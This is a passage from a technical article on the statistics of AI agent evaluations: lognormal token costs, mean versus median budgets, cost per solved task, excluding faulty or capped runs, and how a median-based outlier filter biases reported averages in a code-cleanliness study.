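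If many small independent effects multiply to give the token count, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Such a sum tends towards a normal distribution by the central limit theorem, so the token count should be roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is roughly normal.

A lognormal distribution is symmetrical around its median in ratios, so in tokens it stretches further above the median than below it. Suppose a cell has a median of 2 million tokens and a log-spread of 0.30. About two-thirds of runs will fall within a factor of 1.35 of the median, or between 1.48 and 2.70 million tokens. The upper limit is 0.70 million above the median, while the lower limit is 0.52 million below it.

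The long upper tail also makes the mean larger than the median, by a factor of e^(s²/2), where s is the log-spread. At a log-spread of 0.30, the mean is 2.09 million. At 0.66, the estimate for the cleaner CKAN cell, it is 2.49 million.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* offers some evidence that the effects multiply. The standard deviation of cost grew almost in proportion to the mean, increasing by a factor of about 2.1 when the mean doubled. If chance added or removed a fixed number of tokens, cheap and expensive tasks would have the same standard deviation in dollars. The near-proportional growth fits the lognormal model but does not prove it, since any distribution whose spread grows in proportion to the size of the task would show the same pattern.

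The same study concludes that the only way to make spending more predictable is to spend less. That is true of the spread in dollars, but by the same relationship, a task that costs a tenth as much has a relative spread only about 17% lower.

### Where the lognormal model fails

The model assumes that many small effects combine, so it fails when one choice outweighs the rest. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to clean up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. All five runs succeeded, taking 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. In the longest run, which took 97 seconds, the agent entered formulas row by row. In the shortest, which took 40 seconds, it selected the whole column and filled it with a single formula.

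When runs follow two different strategies, their token counts can form two clusters. Suppose five runs use 2 million tokens each and five use 6 million. The median is 4 million, although no run uses close to that many. The log-spread is 0.58, but the conversion from the ratio gives only 0.36 because it relies on the logarithms being normally distributed.

Limits on turns, time or spending cut off the upper tail. Ouyang and colleagues stopped runs at two hours, 500 calls or 30 million tokens. The median GPT-5.4 run on their coding problems used about 20 calls and 0.3 million tokens or less, so these limits would affect only very unusual runs. A limit of 30 calls, however, would stop many long runs at the same point, and the evaluator would never learn what they would have cost. An agent that often hit the limit could appear more consistent than one that usually finished.

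Loops have the opposite effect. An agent that keeps repeating a failed action adds to its cost until it changes course or the harness stops it, which can produce more extreme runs than a lognormal distribution would. Bai and colleagues' thirtyfold gap is hard to explain without loops or something similar. If all 4,000 of their combinations of model and problem were lognormal with a log-spread of 0.34, the largest ratio among them would be about 7. Either some combinations have a much wider spread, or some runs went wrong in a way the lognormal distribution does not cover, or the two runs thirtyfold apart used different AI models.

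A log-t distribution resembles the lognormal near the middle but makes extreme values more likely. TIE, one of the forecasting methods that Ouyang and colleagues tested, uses it for the length of single responses. Choosing between the two distributions takes far more than ten runs, because they differ mainly in how often rare values occur.

An evaluator also cannot identify a loop from the token count alone. In a lognormal cell with a log-spread of 0.30, about 1% of runs use more than twice the median number of tokens, so about one in ten cells of ten runs contains such a run by chance. A loop or a second strategy can produce the same count, and the evaluator has to read the trajectory to tell these causes apart.

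## Choosing the quantity to report and setting aside broken runs

An evaluator has to choose the target quantity, the population value that the reported number should estimate, before deciding which runs to leave out of an average. A company that will pay for 1,000 runs needs the mean, because its total bill will be about 1,000 times the mean. A developer who wants to know what a typical run looks like needs the median. An engineer setting a spending limit that only one run in twenty should reach needs the 95th percentile.

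The more uneven the runs, the further apart these numbers are. For a task with a median of 2 million tokens and a lognormal distribution, they are:

| Log-spread | Median (million tokens) | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 3.28 |
| 0.66 | 2.00 | 2.49 | 5.92 |

At a log-spread of 0.66, a company that uses the median to budget for 1,000 runs will set aside 2 billion tokens but use about 2.5 billion.

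High percentiles are hard to estimate from a few runs. In about 60% of cells of ten runs, no run exceeds the true 95th percentile. An evaluator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance that at least one exceeds it. An evaluator with ten runs therefore has to assume a distribution or combine information from many tasks.

### The precedent from health economics

Medical costs also have a long upper tail, because a few patients have complications, repeat operations or long hospital stays. Thompson and Barber (2000) argued in *How should cost data in pragmatic randomised trials be analysed?* that health planners need the mean despite this skew. A planner finds the budget for a treatment by multiplying the mean cost by the number of patients, and no other summary gives that total.

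In one example, doctors treated heavy menstrual bleeding by removing either the lining of the womb (resection) or the whole womb (hysterectomy). The median cost was £523 for resection and £1,053 for hysterectomy, a difference of £530. The means were £790 and £1,110, a difference of £320. A hospital that relied on the medians would overestimate its savings by about two-thirds, because resection had the longer tail of expensive cases. Similarly, if one agent condition has more very expensive runs, comparing medians can make it look cheaper than comparing total costs would.

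Thompson and Barber objected to statistical guidelines that advised researchers to choose a test according to the shape of their data, because different tests compare different quantities. In a trial on back pain, patients in an exercise programme cost £360 on average, compared with £508 for usual care. A t test, which compares means, gave a p-value of 0.32, so the trial provided no evidence of a difference in mean cost. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the costs, gave 0.02. A researcher who reported only the second result could mislead a planner into expecting the programme to lower total costs.

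A few extreme values make the mean imprecise. Briggs (2000), in *Economic evaluation and clinical trials*, noted that cost analyses need greater statistical power and that this creates an ethical dilemma in medical trials. Evaluators of agents can add runs more freely, since extra runs take only time and money.

Some health researchers favour reporting the median as well as the mean. *The Economic Costs of Childhood Disability*, a literature review, considers the median statistically more appropriate for describing skewed costs but accepts that decision makers budget with the mean, so it recommends reporting both. Both sides therefore use the mean for budgets, but they disagree about how to describe a typical patient.

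Trivedi and Schmitt's headline figure estimates how many fewer tokens someone would use by running every task once on cleaner code. The natural quantity to compare for this purpose is the mean over all runs.

### Cost per run and cost per solved task

Unlike the mean cost per run, the cost per solved task accounts for how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, with six successes at $1 each and four failures at $2 each. The mean cost per run is $1.40, and the mean cost of a successful run is $1. The cost per solved task is the $14 total divided by six successes, or $2.33, which equals the mean cost per run divided by the success rate. A user who can recognise success would pay this much on average by retrying until an attempt succeeded.

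Cost per run and cost per success can rank agents differently. Wang (2026), in *Using Braintrust to eval agentic setups from large-scale Hugging Face data*, analysed 1,781 runs, using a language model to judge which had succeeded. On telecom customer service tasks, GPT-4.1 cost $0.35 per success in a minimal harness and $0.38 in one that let it write code to call its tools. The success rates were 6% and 51%, so the cost per run was about $0.02 and $0.19. The minimal harness cost roughly a ninth as much per run but only slightly less per success. Its cost per success is very uncertain, because it had only one success in 17 runs.

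The gap between tokens per run and tokens per success can be wider on long tasks. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), which tested an agent that controls a robot, long tasks used 5.40 million tokens per run and short ones 1.63 million, a ratio of 3.3. If the tokens spent on failures are included, long tasks used 20.6 million tokens per success and short ones 2.23 million, a ratio of about nine.

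*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) keeps cost and success separate. It calculates costs only for runs that completed the task, because averaging a failed run with a successful one "produces a figure that describes neither". The result is the cost of a successful run. A buyer still pays for the failures, so the paper also reports the share of spending that went to failed runs. If two conditions succeed on different tasks or with different models, comparing only their successful runs compares unlike sets of runs.

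### What failed runs cost

In *SWE-Effi*, Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025) paired five harnesses with three models and tested them on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. With the SWE-agent harness and GPT-4o-mini, failed runs averaged 8.9 million tokens and successful runs averaged 1.9 million. Their statement that failures used over four times the resources of successes is based on these averages.

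Most pairings had a smaller gap, and across all 15 the ratio of failed to successful token use ranged from 0.8 to 13, with a median of 1.6. The averages for successes also rest on few runs, since SWE-agent with GPT-4o-mini solved only five problems. In two harnesses, Agentless and Agentless-mini, the number of calls to the model hardly varied with the outcome, and failed runs used only 0.8 to 1.5 times as many tokens as successful ones. This suggests that much of the extra token use in the other harnesses' failed runs came from agents being free to keep going.

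Failed runs also used more tokens than successful ones in newer measurements, though the ratios were smaller. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, failed runs made about twice as many calls as successful ones and used three times as many tokens, 5.45 million compared with 1.84 million. Alier Forment and colleagues gave every agent the same task in an online code repository, and the median failed run used about twice as many input tokens as the median completed one. Only six of the 46 runs in their main experiment failed, and the runs used different harnesses and models.

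A comparison across tasks can exaggerate how much longer failed runs are than successful ones, because hard tasks take longer and fail more often. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents were compared on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs. That comparison is also imperfect, because more capable agents may take more steps in general.

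Judging runs within a single cell requires comparing runs by the same agent on the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção could not do this because they had only one run for each combination. Bai and colleagues came closer by ranking four runs per problem by cost, and they found that the most expensive runs succeeded about as often as the second cheapest. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the most expensive run in a cell is a failure.

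Failed runs can also be short. Wang found that failed coding runs used more tokens than successful ones, but failed customer service runs used fewer, because the agents gave up early. GPT-4.1 made about three calls per run in the minimal harness with the 6% success rate, compared with 17 to 25 in the other harnesses on the same kind of task.

*ScienceIDE* (2026), which tested agents on scientific code, found the same contrast between models. Unsuccessful runs averaged 48.5 minutes with a Qwen model and 7.7 minutes with a Haiku model. Dropping unusually long runs may therefore remove failures in one evaluation and successes in another, so it can change the pass rate as well as the average run time.

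### Separating faults from behaviour

Some runs go wrong for reasons outside the agent. Exclusion for cause means removing a run because of a documented fault of this kind, whatever the run cost. Poor choices by the agent don't count as a fault, and runs that contain them stay in because the people who use the agent will pay for such choices too.

| Event | Cause | What to do with the run |
|---|---|---|
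| An API timeout ends the run | Provider or network fault | Exclude and re-run |
| The container crashes | A fault if the host machine failed, behaviour if the agent exceeded a reasonable memory limit | Find the cause in the log before deciding |
| The harness retries after hitting a rate limit | Provider limit on requests | Keep the token count, but do not use the run time |
| The agent loops on one file | Behaviour | Keep |
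| The agent reaches its turn cap | Usually behaviour | Keep and mark as capped |
| The agent gives up early | Behaviour | Keep |

Rate limits need separate treatment because they affect only some metrics. When a provider refuses a request, the harness usually waits and sends it again. The wait adds nothing to the agent's history, so the token count remains valid. But the run takes longer, and the prompt cache may expire during the wait, which raises the cost in dollars.

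In *SkillBuffBench* (November 2026), Dong, Wei and colleagues test whether packages of written instructions help agents, with three runs per cell. They count API timeouts, network faults, refused software licences and crashed runners as infrastructure failures. They re-run or flag the affected runs and never count them against the model. If infrastructure failures recur in a cell, they report the cell as "not comparable" instead of averaging the remaining runs.

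Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, also updated in November 2026, sets a stricter rule. Attempts that end in an error or exceed the time limit score zero. If a provider's safety system blocks an attempt, the company re-runs it up to ten times and scores it zero only if every attempt is blocked. The company leaves attempts with missing usage data out of the cost average, since counting their cost as zero would make the agent look cheaper.

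The choice between these rules depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Someone studying an agent's ability will want to exclude network faults, but a customer choosing a service may want to include them, because a provider that often times out is less useful. Faults also increase the customer's spending, by about 1.5% if 3% of runs crash, on average halfway through, and the customer repeats them. An evaluator can report that extra cost separately from the cost of a run that completes normally.

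Crashed containers are the hardest case. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. When the evaluators enforced these amounts as strict limits, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks. The rate fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no limit.

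The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict limits. Most of the gain came above three times the recommended resources, where agents could use methods that had previously run out of memory. On one task, some models began by installing several large data analysis packages, which worked under generous limits but exhausted the memory under tight ones. A different model might have written the mathematics from scratch. The crash results from both the agent's choice and the evaluator's limit, so excluding the run would hide a real difference between agents. Segato recommends giving containers enough spare memory to absorb brief spikes, which prevents many of these crashes.

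### Deciding from the logs

A faulty run can look normal. Alier Forment and colleagues compared agents that used a command line with agents that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to a model. In one configuration, they had written a password setting in the wrong format, so the online service refused every MCP call. The agent still completed part of the task at a plausible cost, and the records showed no error. The agent mentioned the faulty setting only in its closing message.

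The researchers corrected the setting and repeated the run three times, and it succeeded each time. The original run had been the most expensive in the MCP condition, and replacing it reduced the share of MCP spending that went to failed runs from over 40% to 12.9%. Excluding it was legitimate because the fault was documented and lay outside the agent. Since one such decision can change a result this much, evaluators should check every run in every condition for the same faults.

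If evaluators check only the runs that used the most tokens for faults, they will bias the mean even when every fault they find is real. Suppose 80 runs use 2 million tokens each and 20 use 6 million, for a mean of 2.8 million, and a quarter of the logs in each group contain a network error. Excluding every run with an error leaves 60 low-token runs and 15 high-token runs, and the mean is still 2.8 million. If the evaluators check and exclude only high-token runs, 80 low-token runs and 15 high-token runs remain, and the mean falls to 2.63 million. This 6% drop is close to the 7 to 8% effect that Trivedi and Schmitt reported for cleaner code.

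Knowing the condition creates a similar problem, because an evaluator who expects one agent to use fewer tokens may look harder for faults in its runs that use many. It is safer to list the qualifying faults before the experiment, then check every log against the list with the condition and token total hidden. A person reading the logs could still guess from a log's length that the run used many tokens, so a program that searches for specific error codes is better.

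Even this procedure can favour short runs, because long runs are more likely to hit a fault. If each call to the model has a 0.2% chance of a fatal network error, about 4% of 20-call runs will fail, compared with 11% of 60-call runs. Re-running does not remove the bias, because long replacement runs are also more likely to fail. It is better for the harness to retry the failed call and continue the same run. Faults may also be more common in one condition, for example if its slower tests keep network connections open for longer, so a large difference in exclusions between conditions needs an explanation.

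### Runs stopped at a limit

When a harness stops an agent that is still working, the run's cost is only a lower bound on what finishing would have cost. Statisticians call such a value censored. Dropping the run discards the information that it was expensive, while treating its cost as final understates what the run would have cost if the harness had not stopped it.

Suppose two agents each make ten runs, and eight of each agent's runs use 2 million tokens. Without a cap, agent A's other two runs would use 6 million each and agent B's would use 12 million each. The harness stops any run that reaches 5 million.

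| Mean tokens per run (million) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Cap of 5 million, all runs kept | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Cap of 5 million, capped runs dropped | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The cap hides the entire difference between the agents. If users will run them with the same cap, 2.6 million is the right mean for a budget, because it is what those users will pay for. It is wrong for anyone who plans to let the agents finish. Dropping the capped runs gives 2.0 million, which is wrong for both purposes. The median is also 2 million in every row, and it stays correct as long as fewer than half the runs reach the cap.

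Caps affect many runs in some evaluations. In *ScienceIDE*, the Qwen agent exhausted its budget on 37.3% of attempts. *SWE-smith* (2025) linked 53% of the failures of one coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, to limits on the run. Fan and colleagues, who reported the fourfold ratio, also capped SWE-agent at $1 per problem. Without that cap, some of its failed runs might have cost even more, and some might have succeeded.

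A low cap can also make an agent look efficient. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that short trajectories may result from a good search method or from a harness that stops early or allows few steps. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by recording why each run ended.

Evaluators can avoid most censoring by setting generous limits. Terminal-Bench used Segato's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave every task a limit of eight hours, which the most capable models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the full benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and would have used more if every run had finished.

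## How a median filter works and how it shifts an average

Unlike exclusion for cause, a median filter requires no evidence of what went wrong. The evaluator finds the median of each cell, drops every run that lies too far from it and averages the rest. This is quick, and it prevents the evaluator from making an exception for a favourite run. But the filter uses only the measured values, so it cannot distinguish a network fault from an agent that took a long route. If long routes are part of how the agent normally behaves, dropping them makes the average understate the agent's cost.

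### The rule on ten runs

With the 50% threshold that Trivedi and Schmitt used, the filter has four steps:

1. List the values of one metric for all the runs in a cell.
2. Find their median, m.
3. Keep every run between 0.5m and 1.5m and drop the others.
4. Take the mean of the runs that remain.

Suppose ten runs of one task use the following numbers of tokens, in millions:

1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.6, 3.4, 5.8

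The median m is 2.1 million, halfway between the two middle values, 2.0 and 2.2 million. The filter keeps runs between 1.05 and 3.15 million tokens and drops the last two, which used 37% of the cell's tokens. The mean of all ten runs is 2.50 million, and the mean of the remaining eight is 1.975 million, 21% lower.

The filtered mean is also below the median of 2.1 million, so it is too low both for a buyer who needs the average cost and for a developer who wants the cost of a typical run.

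Other thresholds give different answers for the same ten runs:

| Threshold | Range kept (million tokens) | Runs dropped | Mean of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.68 to 2.52 | 5 | 2.040 |
| 30% | 1.47 to 2.73 | 3 | 2.057 |
| 50% | 1.05 to 3.15 | 2 | 1.975 |
| 100% | 0 to 4.20 | 1 | 2.133 |
| No filter | All | 0 | 2.500 |

A stricter threshold does not always give a lower mean. At 30%, the filter also drops the cheapest run, which raises the mean again. At 100%, the lower limit is zero, so the filter can only remove expensive runs.

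### What Trivedi and Schmitt leave out

Trivedi and Schmitt describe their filter in one sentence. It removed 9.7% of the 660 runs, or about 64, which is close to one per cell. They do not name the metric they filtered on, say whether they excluded a dropped run from all ten metrics, or report unfiltered averages. The company's summary of the study, *A cleaner codebase results in less token usage* by Schmitt, Sarkar and Trivedi, reports the same savings without mentioning a filter.

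The number of runs a filter drops depends on the metric it uses, because some metrics vary much more than others. In runs of about 30 turns, a log-spread of 0.30 for input tokens corresponds to roughly 0.17 for turns, if the number of turns accounts for all the variation. With lognormal data, filtering on tokens would then drop about one run in ten, while filtering on turns would drop fewer than one in a hundred.

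A filter applied to the pass rate would remove failures. Suppose eight runs pass all the hidden tests, one passes 40% of them and one passes none. The mean pass rate is 84% and the median is 100%, so the filter drops the two weak runs and the mean rises to 100%. If most runs in a cell pass no tests, the median and both limits are zero, and the filter drops every run that passed any tests.

The same thing can happen with any count that is often zero, such as returns to files the agent has already edited. On Trivedi and Schmitt's six control tasks, the agent made 75% fewer of these returns on the cleaner side, a difference they trace to three re-reads on a single task. If those three are the total over all runs of that task, most runs had none and the median was zero. A filter applied to this metric would then have removed every run with a re-read and erased the difference, which suggests that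 they did not filter on it.

The difference remains in the published results, so the filter was probably applied to another metric, most likely a token count, and dropped whole runs. The single figure of 9.7% also fits this explanation, since ten separate filters would have dropped ten different percentages. The evidence is indirect, though, because an analysis program can treat a zero median as a special case.

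The filter's effect also depends on whether the evaluator drops a run from every metric or only from the token average. Suppose that in the ten-run example, the run with 5.8 million tokens fails and the other nine succeed. The ten runs use 25 million tokens in total, or 2.78 million per solved task. If the evaluator removes the two flagged runs from every metric, the pass rate rises from 90% to 100% and the tokens per solved task appear to be 1.975 million. If the evaluator removes them only from the token average, the pass rate stays at 90%, but it covers ten runs while the token average covers eight. Dividing that average by the pass rate gives 2.19 million tokens per solved task, which is also too low.

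Trivedi and Schmitt note that all their main results use the filter, including pass rates of 91.3% on cleaner code and 92.1% on messier code. These pass rates are too high if expensive runs failed more often than others, and too low if they succeeded more often.

*Effects of single bout exercise with different cognitive demands on inhibitory control*, a study of reaction times in schoolchildren, describes a median-based filter more fully, so a reader can work out which trials went into each average. The researchers filtered reaction times separately for each child, exercise condition and type of trial. They counted missed and late responses as errors when measuring accuracy but left them out of the average reaction time. They report that the filter removed an average of 9.3% to 13.0% of trials, depending on the type of trial and when the test took place.

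Readers need the unfiltered averages to check how much a result depends on the filter. Vankov (2023), in *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers*, looked at 35 papers on the Stroop effect, a standard psychology experiment in which people name the colour of a printed word. The papers used 25 different methods for handling outliers, and none justified its choice. Vankov then simulated experiments with no real effect. Trying three methods and keeping whichever gave a significant result doubled the rate of false positives, and trying six tripled it. Collecting more data did not reduce this inflation.

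Trivedi and Schmitt give no reason for choosing a 50% threshold, though nothing suggests that they tried several and picked one. A second column of unfiltered results would have let readers see whether the choice mattered.

### Why the filter removes mostly expensive runs

The limits are equally far from the median in tokens but not in ratios. A run has to be below the median by a factor of 2 to be dropped, but above it by a factor of only 1.5.

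A lognormal cell is symmetrical in ratios, so as many runs use more than 1.5 times the median as use less than two-thirds of it. With a log-spread of 0.30, each group contains 8.8% of runs. The filter drops every run in the high group, but in the low group it drops only those below half the median, which make up 1.0% of all runs. It therefore removes more than eight high runs for every low one.

Psychologists faced a similar problem with reaction times, which also have a long upper tail. Many dropped responses more than 2, 2.5 or 3 standard deviations from the mean. Miller (1991), in *Reaction Time Analysis with Outlier Exclusion*, pointed out that because the data are skewed, the mean of the remaining responses underestimates the true average. This rule uses the mean and standard deviation instead of the median, but like a median filter, it sets limits equally far above and below the centre,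 even though the data extend further above it.

### The size of the bias

For a lognormal cell, the size of this underestimate follows from a short calculation. Write the token count of a run as X = m × e^(sZ), where m is the median, s is the log-spread and Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The filter keeps the run if e^(sZ) is between 0.5 and 1.5. Taking logarithms and dividing by s, it keeps the run if Z is between a and b, where:

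a = ln(0.5) ÷ s and b = ln(1.5) ÷ s

Let Φ(z) be the probability that Z is less than z. The filter then keeps a share of runs equal to Φ(b) − Φ(a).

To find the mean of those runs, multiply each possible token count by its probability density and add up the results between a and b. If φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, the quantity to add up is m × e^(sz) × φ(z). This simplifies because e^(sz) × φ(z) equals e^(s²/2) × φ(z − s). In other words, weighting each run by its tokens shifts the bell curve to the right by s without changing its shape. The total between a and b is therefore m × e^(s²/2) × [Φ(b − s) − Φ(a − s)], and dividing by the share of runs kept gives:

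mean of kept runs = m × e^(s²/2) × [Φ(b − s) − Φ(a − s)] ÷ [Φ(b) − Φ(a)]

*truncLognormal*, Miranda and Yee's manual page for a set of functions in the statistical language R, gives the same formula for any lower and upper limit. Gundersen (2024) derives the single-limit version in *Expectation of the Truncated Lognormal Distribution* and checks it against a million simulated values.

The first part of the formula, m × e^(s²/2), is the mean of all runs, and the filter multiplies it by the ratio of the two brackets. The first bracket is the share of all tokens that the kept runs used, and the second is the share of runs kept. The filter lowers the mean whenever the first share is smaller than the second.

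At a log-spread of 0.30, a is −2.31 and b is 1.35. The filter keeps 0.912 − 0.010 of the runs, or 90.1%. These runs use 0.8535 − 0.0045 of the tokens, or 84.9%. Dividing 0.849 by 0.901 gives 0.942, so the filter lowers the mean by 5.8%.

| Log-spread s | Runs dropped | Share of dropped runs above the median | Change in mean | Filtered mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.2% | 99% | −1.3% | 1.01 |
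| 0.30 | 9.9% | 89% | −5.8% | 0.99 |
| 0.40 | 19.7% | 79% | −11.1% | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 29.2% | 72% | −16.4% | 0.95 |
| 0.66 | 41.6% | 65% | −24.9% | 0.93 |

The bias grows quickly with the log-spread. An evaluator could reasonably ignore it at 0.20, but at 0.66, the rough estimate for the cleaner CKAN cell, the filter drops about four runs in ten and lowers the mean by a quarter. A filter meant to remove a few odd runs therefore removes the most runs from tasks where large differences are normal.

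The last column compares the filtered mean with the median. At log-spreads of 0.30 and above, the filtered mean is below both the true mean and the median, as in the ten-run example. For an evaluator who wants the cost of a typical run, the median is more accurate than the filtered mean.

Limits at equal ratios above and below the median would cause less bias. At a log-spread of 0.30, keeping runs between m ÷ 1.5 and 1.5m removes 17.7% of runs, half from each end, and lowers the mean by 2.3%. This removes nearly twice as many runs as the 50% rule but causes less than half the bias. Some bias remains because a high-token run lies further from the mean in tokens than a low-token run at the same ratio from the median.

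A lognormal distribution truncated at both ends is sometimes the right model. *A left and right truncated lognormal distribution for the stars* (Zaninetti, 2017) gives an equivalent formula for the masses of stars, which have a natural minimum and maximum, so the truncated distribution describes all the stars. An evaluator's limits, however, exclude runs that do happen and that someone pays for.

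The calculation also assumes that no run was distorted by outside faults. If faults have inflated some of the costs, a filter can bring the average closer to the true value. Berger and Kiefer (2021), in *Comparison of Different Response Time Outlier Exclusion Methods*, added artificial outliers to simulated reaction times and tested ten ways of removing them. Leaving the outliers in caused the largest bias, which they measured by how often a statistical test found a difference between two conditions.

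The same can be true of token counts. If faults quadruple the token count of 3% of runs, the unfiltered mean is 9% too high, while the filtered mean at a log-spread of 0.30 is between 5% and 6% too low. The filter gives the smaller error here, but an evaluator could avoid both errors by finding the faults in the logs and excluding only those runs.

### How closely this matches the study

The log-spread of 0.30, which came from the ratios between the most and least expensive runs in Trivedi and Schmitt's cells, also predicts that their filter would drop 9.9% of runs, compared with the 9.7% they report. But fewer cells have a ratio above 2 than this log-spread predicts, because the cost of a run varies much more on some tasks than on others.

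Uneven spreads make it hard to work out the bias in the study's totals. Suppose half the tasks have a log-spread of 0.20 and half have 0.40. The filter then drops 10.9% of runs overall, still close to the published figure. It lowers the total by about 6% if all the tasks cost about the same, by about 9% if the tasks with the wider spread cost four times as much as the others, and by only about 3% if they cost a quarter as much.

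The filter could drop roughly the same share of runs in all three cases, so the 9.7% figure is not enough to determine how far the study's averages moved. The 5.8% figure illustrates what such a filter does to plausible data. Calculating the actual shift would require the token counts of all 660 runs.

### Adding tasks reduces the noise but not the bias

Trivedi and Schmitt argue that their overall figures are reliable despite the noise on single tasks, because they pool hundreds of runs. That is a good argument about random error, which partly cancels in a total.

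The filter's error does not cancel, because it lowers the expected mean of every cell. Suppose every task has the same average cost, ten runs and a log-spread of 0.30:

| Tasks in the total | Typical random error without a filter | Bias from the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | −5.8% |
| 33 | 1.7% | −5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | −5.8% |

The random error is larger than the bias with one task but smaller with three or more. Adding tasks gives steadier results and narrower error margins, but the results still center on a total that is 5.8% too low. If a few expensive tasks make up most of the total, the random error shrinks more slowly.

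The median cancels out of the calculation, so the filter lowers the average by the same percentage for tasks with the same log-spread, whether they use 1 million tokens or 10 million. Running each task more often does not shrink this drop, because the new runs have the same long upper tail and the filter cuts it off at the same place.

If the filter lowered the totals on both sides by the same percentage, the main difference Trivedi and Schmitt report would not change. Pooling does not guarantee equal percentages, because the filter's effect on each side depends on how that side's runs vary.

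### Small cells

The calculation so far places the limits around the true median, but an evaluator has only the median of the runs in the cell. With a log-spread of 0.30, that median is typically off by about 11% with ten runs, 16% with five and 20% with three. If it is 11% too low, the upper limit falls from 1.5 times the true median to 1.34 times, and the filter drops runs it should have kept.

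*Reaction Times and other Skewed Distributions* notes that the median of a small sample also tends to be too high when the data are skewed. At a log-spread of 0.30, it is too high by under 1% with ten runs and about 2% with three, so this bias matters much less than the random error.

A small change in the median can cause a large change in the filtered mean. In the ten-run example, suppose the two middle runs had used 2.25 and 2.3 million tokens instead of 2.0 and 2.2 million. The unfiltered mean rises by 1.4%, from 2.50 to 2.535 million. But the median rises to 2.275 million and the upper limit to 3.41 million, so the filter now keeps the 3.4-million-token run. The filtered mean rises by 10%, from 1.975 to 2.172 million.

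Cells whose runs follow two strategies are affected even more. Suppose an agent is equally likely to use 2 million tokens or 6.5 million, for a true mean of 4.25 million, and the evaluator makes ten runs:

| Split of the ten runs | Chance | Median (million tokens) | What the filter keeps | Filtered mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six or more cheap | 38% | 2.0 | Cheap runs only | 2.0 |
| Five of each | 25% | 4.25 | Nothing | None |
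| Six or more expensive | 38% | 6.5 | Expensive runs only | 6.5 |

In the first and last cases, the filtered mean completely leaves out one of the two strategies. With five runs of each kind, the filter drops all ten, because five used fewer than 2.125 million tokens and the other five used more than 6.375 million. An analysis program then has to report a missing value, skip the task or fall back on the unfiltered mean, and each choice changes the total. With only two runs per cell, the filter drops both if one used more than three times as many tokens as the other, and keeps both otherwise.

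When a cell has an odd number of runs, the median is one of those runs, so the filter always keeps it. In a cell of three, that is a third of the runs, so the average bias is smaller in small cells. At a log-spread of 0.30, the filter lowers the mean by about 4% with three runs and 5% with five, approaching 5.8% as the number of runs grows.

Miller found a stronger version of this effect in filters based on the standard deviation, where the bias differed substantially between conditions with fewer than 10 observations and conditions with more than 20. One reason is that in a small sample, an extreme value inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. Among ten runs, no run can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so a limit of 3 standard deviations never removes any. In the ten-run example, the run at 5.8 million tokens is only 2.56 standard deviations above the mean.

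An advantage of the median filter is that one extreme run hardly moves the median. But the evaluator needs the same number of runs in every cell, or the filter will lower some averages more than others.

Trivedi and Schmitt used smaller cells in a follow-up that tested whether comments in the code explained their results. They made the comments more alike on the two sides of four pairs and repeated the tasks five times per side. They then applied the same filter and compared the results with the original ones from ten runs. The bias in the averages should be similar with five and ten runs, but the filter's limits are less stable in the follow-up because they depend on a median of only five values.

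### Filtering more than once

After dropping runs, an evaluator can recalculate the median from the rest and apply the filter again. Because most of the dropped runs are expensive, the new median is usually lower. The upper limit falls too, so runs that passed the first time may now be above it.

A second pass removes nothing more from the ten-run example. The eight runs left after the first pass have a median of 1.95 million, so the upper limit is 2.925 million, and the largest run used 2.6 million. But if that run had used 3.1 million, the first pass would have kept it and the second would have removed it. The mean would then have been 2.55 million without a filter, 2.04 million after one pass and 1.89 million after two.

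In a large lognormal cell, repeating the filter until no more runs fall outside has these effects:

| Log-spread | Runs dropped, one pass | Runs dropped, repeated | Change in mean, one pass | Change in mean, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9.9% | 12.0% | −5.8% | −7.0% |
| 0.50 | 29% | 38% | −16% | −22% |

Trivedi and Schmitt mention only one pass of the filter, and a single pass at a log-spread of 0.30 drops almost exactly the share of runs they dropped. This match is weak evidence that they didn't repeat the filter, because repeated filtering at a slightly smaller log-spread would drop the same number.

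Repeated filtering is an established practice in reaction time research. *Music-space associations are grounded, embodied and situated* compared cellists with non-musicians. It removed responses more than three standard deviations from each participant's mean and repeated the step until none remained outside that range. This took five passes on average and at most eight, and removed 5.33% of the responses. *A Solution to the Effect of Sample-Size on Outlier Elimination* (Van Selst and Jolicoeur, 1994) used simulations to show how skewed data and sample size affect both single-pass and repeated filtering.

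The cellist study defends the practice by arguing that outliers do not belong to the distribution the researchers want to measure. This is often plausible for reaction times, because a participant who sneezes or looks away responds slowly for reasons that have little to do with the task. An agent that searches the wrong directory for twenty turns, however, is still doing the task, and the tokens it uses are part of what the evaluator set out to measure.

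## How the filter changes a comparison between two conditions

Trivedi and Schmitt report a percentage difference between cleaner and messier code, so the filter does not change their result if it lowers both averages by the same percentage. In general, that requires the runs on cleaner code to be as uneven as the runs on messier code.

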